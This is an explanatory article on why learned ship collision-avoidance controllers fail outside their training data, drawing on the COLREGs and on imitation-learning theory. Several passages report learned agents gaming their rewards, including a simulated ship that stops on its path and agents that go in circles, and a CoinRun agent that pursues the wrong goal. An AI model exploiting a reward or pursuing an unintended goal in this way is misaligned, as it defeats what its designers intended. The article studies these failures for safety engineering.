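# How Learned Controllers Fail in Situations Absent from Their Training, with Evidence from Ship Collision Avoidance

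## Learned controllers, training data and the collision rules at sea

A learned controller is software that turns observations into steering or speed commands using a rule learned from recorded data or simulated practice. Engineers build such controllers for ships, cars and robots, usually because nobody can specify in advance what the machine should do in every situation. A well-known weakness of these controllers is that they can behave badly in conditions that were rare or absent in their training.

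Ship collision avoidance shows the problem unusually clearly. The traffic rules, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs), are public and fairly short. Seagoing ships broadcast their position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so researchers have huge amounts of data on ordinary traffic. A large ship cannot stop or turn quickly, so it may be too late to correct a wrong decision well before a collision.

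### Observation, policy, action

At each time step, a controller receives an observation, applies its policy (the function that maps observations to actions) and issues an action. The ship moves, the surroundings change, and the controller receives a new observation.

Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020), in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for a simulated model ship 1.26 metres long. The controller receives 33 numbers. Six describe the ship's own motion and its position relative to a planned path. The other 27 condense the readings of 180 range sensors into nine sectors, giving for each sector how close the obstacles are and how the nearest moving one is travelling. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers that outputs a forward force and a turning moment. Because it receives no other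 information, it treats a trawler with its nets out the same as a ferry of the same size at the same distance and speed, although the collision rules distinguish between them.

One of the two main ways to obtain a policy is imitation learning, which fits the policy's output as closely as possible to what humans did in recorded situations. Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) did this in *JaxNaviSim* with about 141 million AIS records from more than 30,000 vessels in the Singapore Strait. Their policies steer cargo ships and tankers through recorded traffic, making one decision every ten seconds. In four anchorage areas, policies trained with their stronger imitation method reached the destination in 78 to 93 percent of test passages, but collided with another vessel in 20 to 45 percent. The surrounding ships replayed their recorded tracks and could not give way, which may inflate the collision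 figure, although most vessels in an anchorage are stationary anyway. The policies stayed within about 25 metres of the human track on average, but among closely anchored ships, a course that near to a safe one can still lead to a collision.

A controller trained by imitation also learns little about situations missing from its data. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) describes a network that learned collision avoidance from successful encounters between ships. Such data show how competent crews keep out of trouble, but contain little about what to do once an encounter has gone wrong. A learned policy can cause such a situation through its own small errors.

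Reinforcement learning replaces the record with trial and error, nearly always in a simulator. After each action the policy receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Meyer and colleagues set γ at 0.999, so a penalty a thousand steps ahead weighs about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

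Designers have to express everything they want from the ship in that reward, and plausible values can create a preference that nobody intended. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward for unmanned boats that gives 200 points for reaching the goal, −300 for a collision, −50 for running out of time and −0.01 for every step. Suppose that pressing on ends in a collision with probability p and otherwise at the goal. Ignoring the step penalty, the expected score is 200 − 500p, which is higher than the −50 for waiting until time runs out whenever p is below one half. These terms alone would therefore favor pressing on at a 40% risk of collision, which no shipowner would accept. The full design has further terms, including a penalty for predicted risk, and a separate filter checks each action, so the real boat need not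 behave this way.

Meyer and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem. A ship rewarded only for staying close to the planned path learns to reach the path and stop there permanently. They had to add a reward for forward progress, and they warn that agents in general tend to exploit rewards by standing still or going in circles.

### When use differs from training

The training distribution is the range of situations a controller met in training and how often it met each. Distributional shift is any difference between that distribution and the situations the controller meets in use. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses P_train for the distribution of training samples and P_test for that of later samples, and a shift has occurred when the two differ. A situation is out-of-distribution if it appeared never or almost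 never in training. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed precise definition of "out-of-distribution", and the definition given here doesn't specify how rare "almost never" is.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of a controller's interaction with its surroundings into five parts that can each shift separately: the starting situation, the way observations arise, the way the policy's commands take effect, the physical response, and the reward. In the paper's experiments, the ranking of learning methods varied with the part that was altered. Showing that a controller copes with one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that it copes with the others. Three kinds of change are common for ships.

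The simplest case is an unfamiliar input. A wing-in-ground craft skims just above the water on a cushion of air under its wings, and a controller trained only on ordinary ship traffic would have no experience of anything that moves like it. The collision rules once had a similar gap. They come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. *COLREG*, IMO's summary of the rules, dates the first provisions for these craft to amendments of 2001, which took effect in November 2003.

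Changed dynamics means that the same command moves the ship differently, for example because it carries a different load or a current is running. Pham and colleagues tested the effect of a current in an anchorage. Under one of their models of ship motion, a policy trained in still water reached 93.8 percent of its goals in still water. A policy with the same training reached 76.0 percent when a sea current was added, and one trained with a current reached 88.4 percent. Their current data mostly leave out the tide in the training months but mostly include it in the test months, so even the policy trained with a current was tested in a different kind of current. In a through lane of the strait, training with the current made almost no difference (92 percent of goals with it, 93 without). Pham and colleagues explain that a ship moving slowly between anchored ships accumulates drift over a long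 approach, while a ship in transit crosses the current quickly.

Of the forms of unfamiliar situation, simulators represent changed behaviour by other ships worst. Other ships are part of the controller's environment, and in training they tend to follow the rules. The simulated traffic in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) holds course and speed whenever the rules require it. In Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, the other ship always meets its obligations, even though the method is designed to confront the controller with difficult encounters. This choice is reasonable because any violation must then come from the controller, but a policy trained only on such traffic has no experience of a ship that turns to port when it should turn to starboard. Ships in real traffic do break the rules.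 *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites a fault-tree analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor.

Rare situations differ from absent ones, but a controller may fail in the same way in both. Sinha and colleagues point out that even with no distribution shift, when P_test equals P_train, a model can do badly on inputs that its finite training sample represents poorly. For example, one of the Singapore anchorage areas supplied 22,258 training passages. If a type of encounter occurs independently once in 10,000 passages, the record should contain about two examples. If it occurs once in 100,000, the chance that the record contains none is four in five, even though the traffic hasn't changed and the encounter will eventually happen in a busy port.

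More data from the same waters or simulator would eventually include enough examples of rare situations, but none of situations that never occur in those waters or that the simulator cannot represent. Meyer and colleagues explicitly assumed a calm sea when they trained their ship, represented land as circles, and had other vessels move in straight lines. More training in that simulator would never expose the ship to a current or to another vessel that changes course.

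### What the collision rules require

The COLREGs replaced a set of rules from 1960. They have 41 rules in six parts, plus four annexes, and apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can navigate. They are meant to let two crews who have never spoken predict each other's actions. The wording below follows the Irish Statute Book's *Merchant Shipping (Collision Regulations) (Ships and Water Craft on the Water) Order* (2012), which reproduces the international text.

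Under Rule 2, complying with the other rules does not excuse a crew for neglecting any precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen, or the special circumstances of the case, may require. Special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels involved, may also require a crew to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, so a crew can be at fault for following them too literally.

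Rule 5 requires a proper look-out at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". The printed edition, *COLREG* (2026), keeps that wording, but a machine without microphones cannot meet the hearing requirement.

Rule 8 governs how a ship avoids a collision. If circumstances allow, the ship must take positive action in ample time. A change of course or speed must be large enough for another vessel to notice by eye or on radar, so the rule discourages a series of small changes. The ships must pass at a safe distance, and the crew must keep checking that the manoeuvre is working until the other vessel is past and clear.

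Rules 13 to 18 assign the roles for vessels in sight of one another. In fog, Rule 19 applies instead and imposes different duties.

| Rule | Situation | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | One vessel comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind her beam | The overtaking vessel keeps clear until she is well past; if in doubt, she assumes that she is overtaking |
| 14 | Two power-driven vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side |
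| 15 | Two power-driven vessels cross | The one with the other on her starboard side keeps clear and, if she can, avoids crossing ahead |
| 16 | A vessel has to give way | She takes "early and substantial action to keep well clear", so far as possible |
| 17 | The other vessel has to give way | The stand-on vessel holds course and speed; she may act once the other is plainly failing to, and must act once the other alone can no longer prevent a collision |
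| 18 | Vessels of different kinds meet | A power-driven vessel keeps clear of vessels that are not under command, restricted in their ability to manoeuvre, fishing or under sail |

Burmeister and Constapel (2021), in *Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Sea*, divide an encounter under these rules into four stages. At long range, both ships may manoeuvre freely. Once a risk of collision arises, one must give way and the other must keep its course and speed. If the give-way vessel does nothing, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre, and in the last seconds it must. Burmeister and Constapel observe that most collision-avoidance algorithms cover only the first two stages, because a late manoeuvre requires much more knowledge of how the ship will respond. These algorithms therefore omit the stages that begin when the other ship breaks the rules. The survey covered 48 publications from 2015 to 2020,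 so it offers little evidence about the newest systems.

### Turning "early and substantial" into a number

Rewards and the pass marks of automated tests have to be numbers, but the collision rules contain very few. Rule 13 specifies an angle of 22.5 degrees, but "early", "substantial", "ample time" and "safe distance" have no figures attached. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) treats this as a central difficulty for autonomous ships, and *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) describes the same problem with all 41 rules. Some researchers narrow the task. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) calls Rules 6 (on safe speed) and 8 "particularly tough to quantify" and covers only Rules 14 to 16.

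Other researchers replace the rules' qualitative terms with numerical thresholds. Müller and colleagues write the give-way duty as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and by when. Whenever an encounter has persisted for a time t_p, the ship must turn by at least an angle δ within a further time t_m, and must be off the collision course within 2t_m. Here t_m defines "early" and δ defines "substantial", and their values rest on domain knowledge of open-sea navigation. The formula is precise enough for a computer to check thousands of encounters. But it counts a turn one degree short of δ as a violation, whereas an experienced officer would consider the rest of the situation before calling it one.

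*Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation* (2026) bases its reward on the distance and the time to the closest point of approach, and caps the time horizon for judging risk at 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes before they would meet, two ships closing head-on at a combined 30 knots are 7.5 nautical miles apart, while two closing at a combined 8 knots are 2 miles apart. Whether 15 minutes is early depends on the ships, the sea room and the traffic, which Rule 8 leaves to judgement through the phrase "if the circumstances of the case admit".

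Designers can avoid hard thresholds. One approach in the 2025 review on automation transparency uses fuzzy logic to grade a duty between 0 and 1 and give advice such as "strongly avoid". *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) replaces explicit manoeuvring rules with continuous signals from geometry, proximity and the type of encounter. Both approaches still depend on the designer's judgement, but outsiders will find it harder to see because it is expressed in the shape of a curve or the weight on a term.

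Translating the collision rules into training sometimes changes them. Meyer and colleagues reasoned that Rule 18, which protects vessels restricted in their ability to manoeuvre, required their ship to give way in every encounter because it was much smaller than the vessels around it. But Rule 3 reserves that status for vessels restricted by the nature of their work, such as dredging or laying cable, and size alone does not qualify. The controller therefore learned a simpler set of rules, in which it never has to stand on. Müller and colleagues also train only the give-way duties, but they say openly that these are a selection. This leaves the least practice for Rule 17, which a ship needs when the other vessel fails to act.

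A controller's overall compliance rate in tests can make it look much safer than it is, because a rule of the form "if an encounter arises, turn" counts as satisfied when no encounter arises. Müller and colleagues found that their baseline controller complied in 95.7 percent of all test scenarios, but in only 78.3 percent of those in which the rule applied.

Rule 2 cannot be reduced to fixed penalties. If a designer penalises every breach of Rules 13 to 17, the penalty also falls on the justified departures that Rule 2 may require. To exempt those departures, the designer would have to list the special circumstances in advance, but Rule 2 is meant for circumstances that nobody has listed. Human crews have been able to work with this because, as Burmeister and Constapel note, courts have interpreted the rules case by case, after the event. A developer, however, has to set the penalties before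 the ship sails.

That difference in timing matters for blame as well as for design. Developers may know about a situation that is missing from their controller's training. Meyer and colleagues, for example, listed the calm sea as a numbered assumption, and anyone who has read Rule 18 knows that wing-in-ground craft exist. Other situations may have occurred to no one, or may be ones that only a long search of the simulator would find. Courts deal with part of this as foreseeability, but every failure of a learned controller first raises the factual question of what a developer could have known beforehand.

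## Theory: why a controller's errors grow outside its training data

A developer can learn some things from mathematics before anyone tests the particular ship. One result is that a policy trained to imitate recordings of competent crews can make small errors that carry it into situations the recordings lack. It imitates the crews less reliably there, so it may drift further.

### From one mistake to many

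In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) turned this intuition into a bound. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step receives a penalty between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the learned policy picks a different action from its teacher's in situations the teacher visits. A test on held-out recordings, which come from the same source as the training recordings but were not used in training, estimates ε.

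If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the expected extra cost would be at most Tε. But a mistake can take the controller to a state that the teacher never visited, and ε carries no information about its behaviour there. The worst case is that it then pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The probability that it ever leaves the teacher's track is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, which is Tε. Multiplying the two gives

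J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of the task.

If T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the controller agrees with its teacher on 99.9 percent of steps. Tε is 0.1, but the bound is 10, a tenth of the largest possible cost. For a controller that decides every ten seconds, as Pham and colleagues' policies do, 100 steps last about 17 minutes. Doubling the passage to 200 steps doubles Tε to 0.2 but quadruples the bound to 40.

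The expected number of mistakes reaches the full 10 only if all the error falls on the first step (a 10 percent chance of a wrong action there and none later) and the controller never recovers. If the same error is spread evenly, the reasoning above gives about 5, because a mistake at step 60, for example, can affect only the 41 steps from there to the end. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which each output becomes the input to the next prediction. The formula for that example gives 4.7 expected mistakes with these values of T and ε. Mistakes therefore do grow quadratically in some problems, although the constant varies.

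The size of the gap depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uTε, if ε is now measured in the situations the learned policy itself reaches. If u is 5, the bound in the example is 0.5. For a ship, u depends heavily on sea room. An officer who takes over after a wrong turn in open water can correct it in a few minutes, but the same turn close to an anchored tanker may make a collision unavoidable. In that case u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

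### Training on the controller's own mistakes

The uTε bound requires a low error rate in the learner's own situations, and training only on recordings of the teacher can't ensure that. Ross and colleagues proposed a training procedure that can, called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developer first trains a policy on the teacher's recordings, then lets that policy steer and records the states it reaches. The teacher labels each state with the action it would have taken. The developer adds the labelled states to the data, retrains on the full dataset, and repeats. Over the rounds, the data come to include situations that the controller's own errors produce, along with the teacher's actions for recovering from them.

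One of their experiments used a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A human demonstrated the steering, producing about 1,000 data points per lap, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from game images. Plain imitation did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The plain imitator often got stuck against an obstacle, a position that its data didn't contain. More demonstrations again did not help, but DAgger's later rounds included that position and how to get out of it.

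DAgger is still in common use, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard method for reducing compounding errors. But DAgger's guarantee assumes a strongly convex training loss, a condition that fits the simple controllers in those games better than it fits neural networks. DAgger also needs a teacher who can give the right action in any state the half-trained controller reaches, which requires letting that controller steer. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real ship it would mean deliberately approaching collisions so that an officer could give the correct action.

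DAgger's second limit, which matters more here, is that it collects only states that the controller reaches in its training environment. If every vessel there follows the rules, the data will contain no examples of vessels breaking them, however many rounds are run.

### Is the growth really quadratic?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic growth comes partly from how people analysed and trained imitators. The older argument adds up the chances of a mistake over all T steps. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the policy departs from the teacher anywhere in a whole passage. If the policy applies one rule at every step and is trained to maximize the probability it assigns to the teacher's actions (log-loss training), this chance shrinks roughly as log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrated passages and |Π| the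 number of candidate policies. A departure adds at most T to the policy's shortfall relative to the teacher, so the expected shortfall is of order T·log|Π|/n, which grows linearly with T. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's normalized shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task.

This result assumes that the teacher is deterministic and, more importantly, that its policy is among the candidate policies. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that errors grow strongly with task length under plain imitation and less strongly under DAgger. The paper compares this with Foster and colleagues' findings and suggests that the growth comes more from misspecification, meaning that no candidate policy matches the teacher, than from too few demonstrations.

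Misspecification seems likely at sea. An officer acts on lights, radio calls and the look of another ship's wake, none of which appear in AIS records. A policy that receives only AIS data cannot reproduce decisions that depended on these cues, however many passages it learns from. Foster and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason not to treat T²ε as universal, but it does little to justify confidence in a ship controller that learned from tracks alone.

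### Continuous rudders and engines

Both the quadratic bound and Foster and colleagues' improvement count an action as either the same as the teacher's or different. That works for a game with four buttons, but a rudder angle varies continuously. If the officer ordered 5 degrees, a policy that outputs 5.02 counts as wrong. Such small differences will occur on practically every step, so ε is 1 and both bounds are useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple learning problem in which n exact examples reduce the average error to about 1/n, while the expected rate of exact mismatches stays at 1.

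Measuring the size of each error instead avoids that difficulty, but errors can still grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for some systems, an imitator's error in use is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the smallest error achievable on the teacher's situations, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, the factor 1.05^T is about 131. The systems in the proof are stable, so disturbances die away by themselves, and the teacher is smooth and predictable. The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a similarly simple policy. If the system may be unstable, the factor becomes 2^T and the policy no longer has to be simple for the result to hold. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 could then reach the ceiling in ten steps.

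A one-dimensional example of theirs shows where the growth comes from. Let x be the offset from the intended track, and suppose that it changes at each step according to

x_next = sρx + u

where u is the control, ρ is 1.05, and s is either +1 or −1 but the learner does not know which. Close to the track, any smooth policy that is zero on the track behaves like u = kx for some number k. The offset is therefore multiplied at every step by k + 1.05 if s is +1, or by k − 1.05 if s is −1. Choosing k = −1.05 removes the offset at once in the first case, but in the second it more than doubles the offset at each step and flips its sign. No choice of k makes both factors smaller than 1 in size. A teacher who stays exactly on the track never reveals s, so the demonstrations don't help.

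Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on the stable system from their proof. As training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the deviation when the policies controlled the system rose. Random control inputs eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself unless it is consistently pushed the wrong way. This is an extreme case, built to be difficult, but it shows that a policy can score well on held-out demonstrations and still control the system badly.

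Error growth stays limited if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual track to include the teacher's corrections. A learner with an accurate model of how the system responds to its commands can also avoid the problem, at least in principle. The theorem applies only to policies fitted only to recordings, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the policy is trained on the results of its own actions.

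Robot builders were already using another remedy, action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without taking a new observation. On Simchowitz and colleagues' test system, it avoided the exponential growth in error. A common explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that made a new decision at every step, but from an observation several steps old, did as well as chunking or better. They conclude that chunking does reduce compounding error, but not because it involves fewer decisions. They attribute part of the benefit to relying on older observations and, in some settings, part to an effect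 like averaging over several different policies. Acting on old observations is riskier for a ship whose neighbour has just altered course than for a robot arm on a table.

Another proposal is to round continuous actions to a fixed set of values. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) does this and tries to limit the rounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues had warned that rounding errors can also grow exponentially, so the method's success depends on how the ship responds to small errors, and rounding doesn't change that response.

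### When the surroundings change

So far the surroundings have stayed the same and the controller has brought the unfamiliar situations on itself. A move to another port changes the situations whatever the controller does. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied this for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a ship must give way. For a decision rule h chosen from some class of possible rules, their bound has the form

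error_new(h) ≤ error_train(h) + D + λ

The term error_train(h) is how often the rule is wrong in the training waters. This is the only term that ordinary testing measures.

D measures how much the two places differ in ways that can affect the output of rules in this class. Any two rules in the class disagree with each other at some rate in the training waters and at some rate in the new ones. D is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of rules, which is half of what the paper calls the "HΔH-divergence". A change in the colour of the water, for example, does not change D if the controller has no camera. A developer can estimate D from unlabelled data, such as AIS tracks from both ports, without knowing the right decision in any of them.

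λ is the combined error, over both places, of the single rule that does best in the two together. If λ is large, no rule in the class suits both, and success in training is no guide to the new waters. Buoys are an example. A ship entering harbour in Europe keeps red buoys on her port side, but in the Americas on her starboard side, so no rule that relies on colour alone can be right in both. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the new waters, which a developer usually lacks before going there.

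To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that defines λ. In the new waters, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there exceeds the rate in training by at most D, and in training they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new waters is therefore at most its training error plus D plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors in training and in the new waters. If a controller is wrong 3 percent of the time in training, D is 0.10 and λ is 0.02, it is wrong at most 15 percent of the time in the new waters.

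In practice we estimate D from samples, so the full theorem adds a term for sampling error. For a class of rules with a VC dimension of 100 (a standard measure of complexity), a million samples from each place and 95 percent confidence, this term is about 0.22. Neural networks are usually far more complex than this, so the bound easily exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. For a modern controller, the formula is mostly useful as a list of what can go wrong.

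### Weights cannot replace missing examples

A natural response to a move to a new port is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the traffic there. The weight of each type of encounter is its frequency in the new port divided by its frequency in the training data, so a type that makes up 1 percent of the port's traffic and 0.1 percent of the training data gets a weight of 10. If the right decision in each situation is the same in both places, the weighted training error equals, on average, the error in the new port.

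Reweighting cannot correct for a situation that never appears in training, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero and there is no example to apply it to. Suppose that 2 percent of encounters in the new port involve a kind of vessel that is absent from the training data. Two controllers behave identically except that one always handles this vessel correctly and the other always gets it wrong. Their error rates in the new port differ by two percentage points, but any weighted score computed from the training data is the same for both, whatever the weights, because they make the same decision on every example. Identifying the better controller requires information from outside the data, such as new examples, a simulator that includes the vessel, or a rule written by an engineer.

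Very rare examples cause a milder form of the same problem. If a kind of encounter occurs once in 10,000 passages in training and once in 100 in use, each example gets a weight of 100. A record the size of the Singapore anchorage's would contain about two such examples, and the controller's behaviour in one percent of its future work would depend on them.

If a situation occurs with probability p in each encounter, independently, then a set of n encounters contains no examples of it with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/10,000 and n = 5,000, this probability is 0.61. At the same p, a 95 percent chance of at least one example requires about 30,000 encounters, and an expected total of 100 examples requires a million. Real encounters are not independent, because fog, fishing seasons and strong tides produce clusters of similar encounters. A set of 5,000 encounters from one calm summer therefore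 provides less information than 5,000 independent ones.

One such situation matters little if it occurs once in 10,000 encounters, but there may be very many of them. If there were 1,000 kinds of unusual encounter, each with that frequency, together they would make up a tenth of all encounters. A training set of 5,000 encounters would miss about 607 of these kinds. The controller would then have a 6 percent chance of meeting one of the missing kinds in its next encounter, and would meet one about every 17 encounters on average. I made up the figure of 1,000, and nobody knows the true number. But if there are many rare kinds, a developer who correctly judges each one improbable may still be wrong to expect that the controller will meet none of the missing ones in service.

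### Worst cases and actual ships

The results for imitation and for a change of waters are upper bounds. A controller with ε = 0.001 over 100 steps may incur an extra cost of 10, but it may also incur 0.1 or less, and the problems that reach the upper bound are ones theorists constructed to do so. A controller may also work in the new port despite a large D, because its rule may happen to be right there. Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound, but it guarantees only that each simple learning method does this badly on some system, and a container ship in a traffic lane may not be such a system.

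The formulas also do not indicate where a failure would occur, because their terms are averages or maxima over all situations. A developer who knew every term exactly would still not know whether the danger lay in fog, in a tug with a long tow, or in a ferry that turns the wrong way. These results make it hard to claim that nobody could have expected a learned controller to fail in unfamiliar conditions, but they do not show that anyone could have predicted the specific encounter in which it failed.

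### How a good test score can hide the problem

Rarity alone can keep a failure out of a test. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 encounters has about a 90 percent chance of being absent from a test set of 1,000. If it appears once and the controller fails, the score drops by only a tenth of a percentage point. Scores on even a very large test set can mislead if it comes from the same source as the training data.

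D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different predictors that score about equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic in which infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.1 per day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2. The two models therefore fit the early case counts equally well, and more data from those weeks would not separate them. Which one the fitting returns depends on something arbitrary, such as its starting values. But if nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the standard equations give a peak of about 15 percent of the population infected at once in the first case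 and about 1.5 percent in the second.

The same thing happens with larger models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. All scored within a fraction of a point of 75.9 percent on the usual test, but their performance on altered images varied substantially. They also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that performed about equally well on a mainly British population. A predictor's performance on that population was only weakly correlated with its performance on people from other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135), so choosing the one with the best test score would have been little better than choosing at random. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the more general point that performance outside the training distribution is underspecified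 by definition, since the training objective contains only data from inside it.

A controller for a stand-on ship might be trained only with vessels that always give way. It could learn to hold course because the other ship is visibly turning, and to act if it is not, or it could learn to hold course whatever the other ship does. These two policies score the same in training and on any test from the same simulator, and chance may determine which one is deployed.

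Causal confusion can make a bad controller score higher on the test than a good one, whereas underspecification only lets it score equally well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driver very well, because the light and the braking go together in the recordings. On the road, the light comes on only after the imitator brakes, so an imitator that waits for the light doesn't stop for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard makes the imitator a better driver, even though it has less information.

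De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in several games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, the imitator that saw this display predicted held-out expert actions more accurately than the one that didn't, but played worse. They also reprint driving results by Wang and co-workers, who trained the same network with and without a history of the car's own positions. The version with the history had the better prediction score on recorded driving (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), so a developer choosing by that score would have picked it. In use, however, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

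A ship's rate of turn can mislead a policy in the same way as the brake light. A large ship that has started to turn usually keeps turning for a while, so its current rate of turn predicts the officer's next order well. A policy could learn to turn when the ship is already turning and to hold course otherwise, and it would match the officer at nearly every recorded step. It would miss only the steps on which a turn begins, which are the ones that prevent collisions. Recordings alone generally cannot separate the causes of an expert's actions from variables that merely correlate with them, so De Haan and colleagues intervene, either by asking an expert about selected states or by running candidate policies and comparing their rewards.

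In goal misgeneralization, a controller keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them for the wrong purpose, so its failure can be harder to recognize than an incompetent controller's. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but generally ran past the coin to the end. The reward was correct throughout, unlike the faulty rewards that taught Meyer and colleagues' ship to stop on its path. Going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent learned to go right, which was apparently easier.

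An overall score can hide even this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent picked up the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, and the normally trained agent's rate was only 3.63 percentage points higher. That small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, even though a 59 percent success rate looks like a half-learned skill.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show why competence can make matters worse. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Acting at random would usually have scored about zero. Shah and colleagues mean that the agent's behaviour fits one aim well and the intended aim badly, not that it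 has desires or even a stored representation of a goal. Behaviour can still fit more than one aim. Langosco and colleagues, for instance, had to run further tests to rule out that their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right.

A ship controller could learn "turn to starboard" instead of "keep clear" in the same way, because a starboard turn usually keeps the ship clear in ordinary head-on and crossing encounters. If an oncoming vessel wrongly turns to port, the controller may execute a starboard turn well and still steer the ship into the other vessel's path.

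More variety in training can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But in a maze game from the same paper, the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the reward had appeared over quite a large area. The amount of variety needed therefore differs between tasks, and in both games the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

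## Experiments with learned ship controllers in unfamiliar waters

Meyer and colleagues ran an early test of a learned ship controller outside its training setting, using a digital copy of the Trondheim Fjord in Norway. They thought the fjord would be the most representative place to train the controller, but its coastline is so intricate that simulating the ship's 180 range sensors there would have taken too much computing. They instead trained the controller in their artificial sea of circular islands and ships on straight courses.

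The researchers built the test version of the fjord from laser-scanned terrain on a 10-metre grid and added ships that followed AIS tracks recorded there in early 2020. One route ran out through the mouth of the fjord in heavy two-way traffic. Another crossed the fjord from the city of Trondheim, where most of the other ships were larger. The hardest route went through Froan, an archipelago of hundreds of small rocky islands off the coast, and ended in a narrow strait used by small, fast vessels.

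In separate simulations of simple open-water encounters, the controller did well. It turned to starboard for an oncoming ship, even when that ship's angle varied by up to 5 degrees either way. In crossing encounters, it passed behind the other ship unless that ship approached at an angle of more than 45 degrees, in which case the controller crossed ahead with a good margin. Rule 15 discourages crossing ahead, so it is debatable whether the controller did well in those cases.

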